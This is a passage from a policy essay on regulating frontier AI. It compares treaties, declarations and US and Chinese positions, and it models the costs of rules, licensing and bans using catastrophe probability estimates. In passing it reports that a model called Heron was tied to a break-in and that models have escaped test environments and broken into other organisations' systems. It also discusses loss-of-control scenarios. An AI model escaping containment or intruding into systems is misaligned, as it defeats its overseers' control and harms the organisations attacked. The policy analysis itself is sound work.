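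The convention has been less successful with weapons that members did not declare. Syria joined in 2013 and gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but international investigators found that its air force used sarin again in 2017. Russia then used its UN Security Council veto to block the renewal of the investigators' mandate. Any member may demand a surprise inspection of another, but none ever has, partly because a mistaken accusation would be embarrassing.

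The Soviet case shows why an AI treaty would need inspections. Data centres can also be reasonably compared to chemical plants, since both are large, expensive and mostly used for legal business. But few companies wanted to sell nerve gas, whereas superintelligence could be enormously profitable, so the temptation to cheat would be stronger. The chemical treaty also took twelve years to negotiate, from 1980, when a working group in Geneva started on it, to 1992, when negotiators finished the text.

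### What the Call for Control and the Paris declaration ask for

None of the governments involved in the main diplomatic efforts of late 2026 proposed anything like MIRI's treaty. On 21 September the leaders of Finland and Norway published a joint appeal with other governments, the President of the Republic of Finland's *A Call for Control of Frontier AI Models* (2026). It makes three requests:

- Companies should develop safety protocols that include mandatory testing before release and evaluation by qualified outsiders.
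- Governments should coordinate their standards and share reports of serious incidents.
- UN members should "explore creating" an institution that could set standards, enable verification and bring states together when models cross capability thresholds.

The first signatories were leaders or foreign ministers of 20 countries, along with Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission. Canada and Germany were the only G7 members among those countries. The United States and China did not sign.

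The Call for Control proposes an institution that could call a meeting if Heron crossed a threshold for hacking. The proposal would not ban or pause anything, so each government would then have to act under its own laws. A meeting could still help governments share information. After the break-in at Hugging Face, for example, they could have compared what they knew instead of waiting for OpenAI to inform each of them. But the institution would need test results to know when to call a meeting, and the United States, where most of the relevant companies are, has not agreed to supply them.

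At a meeting he hosted on 9 November, French President Emmanuel Macron asked companies as well as governments to sign a declaration. The *Paris Declaration on AI safety and security* (Government of the Netherlands, 2026) lists nine countries and nine companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Mistral AI. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent took part, but the United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, according to *AI firms sign Macron’s Paris Call* (Stanciuc, 2026).

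| G7 member | Signed the Call for Control by 21 September | Signed the Paris declaration |
|---|---|---|
| Canada | Yes | Yes |
| France | No | Yes |
| Germany | Yes | No |
| Italy | No | No |
| Japan | No | Yes |
| United Kingdom | No | Yes |
| United States | No | No |

Several of the declaration's promises go further than the Hiroshima code, although it does not commit any of the nine countries to a ban. The companies promised to build mechanisms that can shut down the models they control, including during training and internal use. They also agreed to disclose known risks and, "where appropriate and proportionate", to support independent evaluation. Governments and companies agreed to publish the less sensitive results of their tests in a standard format, so outsiders can compare them, and to work on early warnings of serious incidents.

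In its strongest passage, the declaration commits signatories to "strict compliance" with safety standards that national authorities set or recognise. This adds little for a company in a country with no such standards. CeSIA, the French AI safety centre, complained that the declaration lacked means of enforcement, and Stanciuc notes that it contains no shared limits on risk. The declaration's main advantage over the Call for Control is that American developers signed it even though their government did not.

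The heads of some of these companies had already asked for international rules. At a UN Security Council meeting on 23 September, Anthropic's Dario Amodei proposed narrow agreements that every country could support, such as a ban on using AI to develop biological weapons, according to Xinhua's *UN meeting calls for stronger governance, global cooperation on frontier AI* (2026). He also wanted ways for states to verify what frontier models can do. Verification would matter more than the ban, because the Biological Weapons Convention already bars its members from developing such weapons by any means.

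Britain intends to continue this work when it leads the G20 in 2027. Its foreign secretary, Ed Miliband, told the Security Council that Britain would seek a single set of global standards (Borenstein and Peltz, 2026, *Heads of AI firms tell UN Security Council*).

### What the United States and China say they want

The US government objects to international control of AI in principle. Its science adviser, Michael Kratsios, told a UN meeting in 2025 that the United States rejected "centralized control and global governance of AI", according to the Arms Control Association's *UN Addresses the Promise and Perils of AI*. A year later he told the Security Council that worries about control were no reason to pause development. He said the United States wanted its allies and partners to share in AI's benefits.

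Xinhua's *World leaders call for stronger AI safeguards at UN General Assembly* (2026) reported that Trump told the assembly in September that the United States "totally rejects" any "globalist scheme" to control AI. At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders in Shenzhen on 19 November, he called the technology "almost completely good" but said its bad elements needed careful management. He opposed "any form of robust regulation", according to IANS's *Trump opposes AI curbs at APEC, acknowledges risks* (2026).

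China presents itself as more open to international rules. Its UN ambassador, Fu Cong, called for equal attention to development and security, according to Xinhua's Chinese-language report on the Security Council meeting. China is not opposed to international oversight within a UN framework, according to The Irish Times' *Are global controls needed for AI?* (2026). The Business Times' *‘Under human control’* (2026) reported that President Xi Jinping urged safeguards to keep AI under human control when he visited the White House in September. In Shenzhen, though, he spoke of AI mainly as a source of growth and encouraged countries to adopt it more widely.

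China's support for the UN has required few concessions so far. As long as the United States refuses any global institution, nobody has to ask China to open its data centres to foreign inspectors. A promise to accept such inspections if the United States did the same would be much better evidence of what China wants than its general support for the UN.

After Xi's visit, the US and Chinese governments announced a narrower agreement on a channel for handling AI incidents and a dialogue on AI in November (Wu, 2026, *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety*). Bessent said on 10 November that they also expected to exchange best practices for testing advanced models before release (*US-China AI cooperation and competition*, 2026).

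If a model escaped in one country and attacked networks in the other, an alert could keep the victim from mistaking the accident for a deliberate attack. But public statements before the November talks did not explain who would staff the channel or what would happen after an alert, according to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026).

BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026) reported that Trump and Xi went further in Shenzhen and agreed to set basic safety rules. This is weak evidence of a major policy change, especially as Trump spoke against robust regulation the same day. If the two governments write such rules, a duty to report escaped models would be the easiest to start with, since they have already agreed to warn each other and would not need to inspect any chips.

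## Comparing the costs of regulating too little and too much

If the EU banned models like Heron, providers could challenge the ban in court as disproportionate. Judges would ask whether the ban helps achieve its aim, whether a less restrictive measure would work equally well, and whether the burden is too great for the benefit. The ban could fail the second test if licensing gave the same protection. But EU judges give legislators wide discretion on complex technical questions, and they strike down a law on this ground only if it is "manifestly inappropriate". In the Fedesa case of 1990, the Court of Justice upheld a ban on giving certain hormones to farm animals, although the industry argued that the ban had no scientific basis.

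EU judges also accept precaution as a reason to act, within limits. In 2002 an EU court upheld a ban on an antibiotic in animal feed, although scientists had not yet established that this use made human infections harder to treat. The court added that a "purely hypothetical" risk would not be enough. The risk suggested by Heron's inconclusive pathogen tests might well be more than hypothetical, because they measured an existing model's abilities. A ban on a system that nobody has built would be harder to defend, though legislators could cite tests of its predecessors.

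The legal test can stop a careless ban, but it leaves politicians to decide how much burden a given risk justifies.

### Can precaution guide a decision?

Some versions of the precautionary principle require much more than EU courts do. In 1998 a group of environmentalists, scientists and officials declared that whoever proposes a risky activity should bear the burden of proof. *Beyond the Precautionary Principle* (Sunstein, 2003) objects that this strong version gives no guidance, because every option, including doing nothing, creates some risk.

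Releasing Heron might help someone make a pathogen, but blocking it might leave a hospital with a security flaw that Heron would have found before criminals did. Nobody can prove either choice safe, so the strong precautionary principle forbids both. Sunstein thinks people overlook this because they care more about losses than about missed gains, and pay more attention to dangers that come easily to mind.

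Sunstein (2006), in *Irreversible and Catastrophic*, proposed narrower principles. When harm is irreversible and regulators don't know how large or likely it is, they should accept some losses now to keep the ability to prevent it later. When a catastrophe is possible, they should take special precautions against the worst case. For Heron, the first principle could mean a temporary ban on publishing the weights, so that the provider could still withdraw the model if it proved dangerous.

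These principles avoid forbidding everything because they apply only to particular kinds of harm. The objection still partly applies, since regulation can also do irreversible harm. If a ban delays a cancer drug by five years, repealing the ban will not bring back the patients who died in the meantime.

Tokson (2024), in *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, recommends a "maximin" strategy for AI, which means choosing the policy whose worst possible outcome is least bad. This strategy is most attractive when nobody can assign probabilities to the outcomes, which is known as Knightian uncertainty. Sunstein suggests in *Knightian uncertainty in the regulatory context* that AI may be such a case. But the philosopher John Rawls, who made maximin famous, thought it suitable only if people also had little to gain by risking a worse outcome. Many people hope to gain a lot from AI,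 so it is doubtful that a broad ban meets this condition. It is more plausible that a narrow ban does, such as one on publishing the weights of models that can help novices obtain a pathogen.

### A worked example

Some invented numbers help to show what the two sides disagree about. Suppose an AI catastrophe would cost 1,000 units and has probability p if governments do nothing. Graduated rules cost 1 unit and halve the risk. A ban costs 10 units and leaves a fifth of the risk, because others may build the system anyway. The expected costs are:

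- no rules: 1,000p
- graduated rules: 1 + 500p
- ban: 10 + 200p

Rules are better than no rules when 500p is more than 1, which means p is above 0.2%. The ban is better than rules when 300p is more than 9, which means p is above 3%.

| Probability of catastrophe | No rules | Graduated rules | Ban |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1 | 1.5 | 10.2 |
| 1% | 10 | 6 | 12 |
| 5% | 50 | 26 | 20 |
| 10% | 100 | 51 | 30 |

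Applied strictly, maximin oddly favours having no rules. No policy removes the risk completely, so the worst outcome is always the catastrophe plus the cost of the policy: 1,000 units with no rules, 1,001 with rules and 1,010 with a ban. Tokson argues more persuasively that regulation is justified if it reduces a meaningful risk of catastrophe, but a government needs at least a rough idea of the probabilities to apply this test.

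The case for a ban is very sensitive to how much risk the ban leaves. If that share is r, the ban is better than rules when

p > 9 / (1,000 × (0.5 − r))

| Share of the risk that remains under a ban | Ban is better than rules when p is above |
|---|---|
| None | 1.8% |
| 20% | 3% |
| 40% | 9% |
| 45% | 18% |
| 50% or more | Never |

A ban that drives development abroad could easily be near the bottom of this table.

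The other inputs are just as open to dispute. If a ban cost 100 units because it delayed important medicines, it would be better than rules only if p were above 33%. Nobody has measured whether duties like the AI Act's halve the risk of catastrophe. If they removed only a tenth of that risk, rules would be the best choice only when p was between 1% and about 1.3%, and the ban would be best above that.

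### How likely is a catastrophe?

Published estimates fall on both sides of the 3% line. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament in which AI experts and "superforecasters", people with an excellent forecasting record, estimated the risk of human extinction. The research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 AI researchers in 2023. Geoffrey Hinton, who shared a Nobel Prize for his work on neural networks, gave an estimate in 2024. The highest figure in the table comes from a worked example by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group.

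| Who | Outcome | Estimate | Best policy in the worked example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Superforecasters (median) | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 0.38% | Rules |
| AI experts in the same tournament (median) | AI causes human extinction by 2100 | 3% | Rules and ban equal |
| AI researchers (median) | AI causes extinction or similarly severe, permanent disempowerment | 5% | Ban |
| Hinton | AI causes human extinction within about 30 years | 10% to 20% | Ban |
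| AI Futures Project | People irreversibly lose control during a full-speed "takeoff" of 18 months | 75% | Ban |

These figures are not strictly comparable, because they cover different outcomes and periods. The 75% figure assumes that AI will go from automating software engineering to outperforming top experts at almost everything in a year and a half. Some prominent researchers would put the risk far lower. *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles, 2026) reports that Yann LeCun and Richard Sutton, both winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest honour, dismiss such concerns as overblown.

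Both the low and the high estimates are open to doubt. The superforecasters expected an AI to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad in about 2035, and the experts expected it in about 2030, but it happened in 2025. This does not show that they were wrong about extinction, but people who underestimate AI progress may also underestimate its dangers. Depending on how the question was worded, between 38% and 51% of the researchers put the risk at 10% or more, so Tokson's statement that a majority of experts do so is true only for some versions of the question.

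Tokson also reports, and disputes, the opposing view that computer scientists present in *AI Snake Oil*. They argue that extinction by AI is so unlike any past event that history cannot help anyone estimate its probability, and that the state should not restrict freedom because of beliefs that reasonable people can reject. Tokson replies that forecasters can break the problem into parts with better precedents, such as building a superintelligence, failing to align it and losing the resulting conflict, and then multiply their probabilities.

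Multiplying the three parts makes the reasoning easier to inspect, but the result is still very sensitive to guesses. Estimates of 80%, 30% and 50% give 12%, which favours a ban in the worked example, while estimates of 50%, 10% and 10% give 0.5%, which favours rules. The Snake Oil argument is a strong reason not to treat either figure as a measurement, but a weaker reason to do nothing, because a government that does nothing is also relying on an estimate.

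### Learning by waiting

The worked example assumes that a government chooses only once, but a real government can delay, learn something and choose again. Suppose p is 2%, where rules are the best policy and have an expected cost of 11 units. If a pause revealed for certain whether the system was dangerous, the government could do without rules in the 98% of cases where it was safe and ban it in the other 2%. The expected cost would fall to 4.2 units, so the pause would be worth up to 6.8. If the pause had only a one in ten chance of revealing whether the system was dangerous, it would be worth less than 0.7.

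*Regulating Transformative Technologies* (Acemoglu and Lensman, 2023) presents the best-known economic model of delaying the adoption of a risky technology. Each sector can keep its old technology or switch to a new one that grows faster but may cause a disaster. If the disaster comes, some of the sectors that switched cannot switch back. Society learns about the risk just by waiting, because each year without a disaster makes it less likely that there will ever be one.

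In their example, there is a 20% chance that a disaster is coming, and if so it arrives after 20 years on average. Half of the sectors using AI could not switch back, and the damage is one to five times a sector's output. After t years without a disaster, the odds that one is coming are the original odds multiplied by e^(−t/20), so the 20% chance falls to about 8% after 20 years and 3% after 40.

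In Acemoglu and Lensman's (2024) model, the best policy is to start with the least dangerous sectors and take about 40 years to adopt AI everywhere. If AI makes the economy grow even faster, the best policy takes almost 60 years. This is because a more powerful technology does more damage when it goes wrong, and a short delay loses little of the long-run benefit when growth is very fast. According to the published abstract, faster growth calls for slower adoption only when the damage is large and proportional to the technology's productivity.

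The 40 years depend on the assumption that society learns equally fast whether or not anyone uses AI, so they should not be taken as a forecast or a target. The model also covers the use of AI across the economy, not the training of more capable models. It supports delaying AI in the most dangerous sectors, much as the AI Act singles out high-risk uses, but it offers little guidance on an AI model like Heron, which could be dangerous in any sector.

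OpenAI's Sam Altman takes almost the opposite view of learning. He told an interviewer that the only appropriate way to deal with AI's risks is to "ship product and learn". The economist Joshua Gans provides some theoretical support for this. He has shown that faster adoption can be better when people learn about a technology's harms by using it, provided they can reverse the adoption. That condition holds reasonably well for a chatbot on its provider's servers, but not for published weights or an escaped superintelligence.

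*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) combines the two kinds of learning. The firm in its model learns both as it scales up a technology and as time passes, but it cannot scale back down. It may know more than the regulator and care less about harm to others. Koh and Sanguanmoo prove that the regulator gets the best worst-case guarantee from an adaptive speed limit, which caps how far the firm may scale up in each period and changes as evidence arrives. Of the policies with this guarantee, it is the only one the regulator would still want to carry out later.

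For Heron, a speed limit might allow 1,000 vetted users in the first month and more each month if nothing went wrong. This is more flexible than a ban or a single decision to release. But the regulator would have to measure the scale that matters and enforce the cap. The model also leaves out rival firms or countries that might ignore the cap.

Waiting to regulate also has little value if governments don't use the time to prepare. *Radical Optionality*, an essay on governing AI, argues that governments should now build their capacity to regulate, whether they are optimistic or pessimistic about AI. Hiring people who can test models, for example, costs little and is useful under rules, licensing or a ban.

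### Who bears the loss

The worked example includes everyone's costs, but a provider bases its decisions on its own. Suppose Heron's provider is worth 5 units and would lose everything in a catastrophe. Precautions that halve the risk save the provider 2.5p, so it will pay 1 unit for them only if p is above 40%. For society, the same precautions are worthwhile if p is above 0.2%. Making the provider liable for the full 1,000 units would not help, because it could not pay more than the 5 units it is worth.

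Guerreiro and colleagues identify a further problem with liability. In their model, a single developer is more optimistic than society about the harm its AI might do, and the regulator cannot observe how optimistic it is. The developer expects to pay little in damages, so liability does not make it careful enough. A tax based on the developer's own estimate of harm also fails, because the developer would pretend to be more pessimistic to lower its tax.

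Under the proposed solution, the regulator first decides whether the developer may release the AI to everyone or only to a limited number of test users. It then uses the results to approve a wider release or order a withdrawal. In the model, this works whatever the developer believes, because the regulator limits the number of users directly. If a release is irreversible, the results come too late to change the decision, so the regulator should approve only AI whose expected benefits already exceed its expected harm.

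This is a good argument for licensing, but the model measures success by the regulator's beliefs. If the regulator is too pessimistic and the developer is right, the same policy blocks useful products. The policy advice also differs from that of an earlier version, in which Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2023) found that neither approval nor compulsory testing was enough, but that testing combined with liability came close to the best result. A conclusion that depends so much on the model's details cannot settle the choice by itself.

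Guerreiro and colleagues see the EU's approach as close to their solution. The comparison is more accurate for the AI Act's bans and supervised trials than for its rules on the most capable models, which providers can release without approval.

Gans finds that rules which apply after harm occurs, particularly liability, perform better than advance restrictions in many scenarios. This is plausible for harms such as biased decisions by a hiring tool, where a victim can sue and the company can pay. But after a pandemic or a loss of control over AI, the company responsible might be insolvent or no longer exist.

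### Rivalry between states

A government may be right to join a shared ban even if it would be right to reject a unilateral one. Suppose p is 5% and two countries could each build the dangerous system. If only one country bans it, half of the risk remains, and that country's expected loss is 35 units, compared with 26 under graduated rules. If both ban it and only a tenth of the risk remains, each country's expected loss is 15 units. With these numbers, each country would want to join once it trusted the other to comply, but a large commercial or military gain from holding out could change that.

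Gan (2026), in *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines*, examines how much safety a leading country could gain without losing its lead. In the paper, a regulator promises to cap the monthly risk of catastrophe and to delay development by no more than 12 months, because the AI Futures Project estimates that a rival would need about a year to catch up. A developer divides its computing power among serving customers, making AI more capable and making it safer.

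Without protection, the final system in Gan's scenario would be about 57 times as dangerous as the limit allows, so safety research has to halve the danger almost six times. Each halving takes 2.9 months if all computing power is devoted to safety, or about 17 months in total. The scenario allows 30 months, made up of 18 months for development at full speed and a permitted delay of 12. If safety research is less than 57% as productive as assumed, the safety work alone would take more than 30 months, and no policy could meet the limits on both danger and delay.

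If safety research is productive enough, the developer can do it first and then follow the original development schedule from a later start date. Computing power grows in the meantime, so the same development work uses a smaller share of it and leaves more for safety. In this scenario, the risk falls from 75% to 8%, and customers lose 13% of the value of AI services over five years. The scenario is based on the AI Futures Project's judgements, and nobody has measured how quickly safety research reduces the risk. Still, the model shows why a fixed pause can be either wasteful or much too short.

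*Agreements Have a Clock* (2026) estimates that a leader can pause alone for at most about 12 months before its rival overtakes it. But this estimate assumes that the rival needs 12 months to catch up, so it provides little independent evidence. If the rival is closer, or can steal the leader's model weights, the safe period is shorter.

People who favour speed can argue that a careful country loses its influence over safety if a careless one overtakes it. This is their best argument against a long pause by one country. It is much weaker against duties that delay developers by a few weeks, and it does not apply to a pause that the rival also observes. Their opponents reply that winning the race achieves nothing if the winner cannot control what it has built.

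### Concentration of power

The worked example leaves out the power that a government would gain by enforcing a ban, including new authority over data centres, chip sales and research. The government could also exempt its own military projects, and would then control a technology that it denied to everyone else. A critic of prohibition can reasonably fear this power more than the economic loss.

Weak regulation can also concentrate power. If only a few companies can afford to train the most capable models, their managers will make decisions that affect everyone without being elected. The expected harm from this is as hard to estimate as the harm from an overpowerful government, so it is unclear which way the omission biases the sum.

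Graduated rules and licences can also serve private interests. In *AI regulation*, Lancieri describes how companies and countries can use regulation to compete with each other. Sunstein gives the older example of European farmers who used the language of precaution against American competitors who relied on genetically modified crops. A large AI company might likewise support a safety test that it can pass and a new rival cannot.

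### When the stakes have no obvious limit

People who want a ban may object that 1,000 units is far too low a figure for human extinction, which would also prevent every future generation from living. If the catastrophe is counted as a loss of a million units and nothing else changes, the ban is better than rules whenever p is above 0.003%.

Defenders of proportionality can reply that this argument would let anyone who can describe a large enough disaster justify a ban on almost any technology, however thin the evidence. The 2002 court ruling offers a sensible limit because it requires some scientific evidence of a danger before regulators can act on precaution. On this view, governments should require tests and incident reports now, and impose tougher measures when these show that a model is dangerous.

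Supporters of precaution can answer that AI already meets such a test. Even the superforecasters' estimate is more than a hundred times the 0.003% threshold, and models have escaped test environments and broken into other organisations' systems. Conclusive evidence might also come too late. This is a strong argument for acting before the proof is complete, but it supports a ban only if the ban would remove much more of the risk than strict licensing would, and nobody knows how large that difference is.
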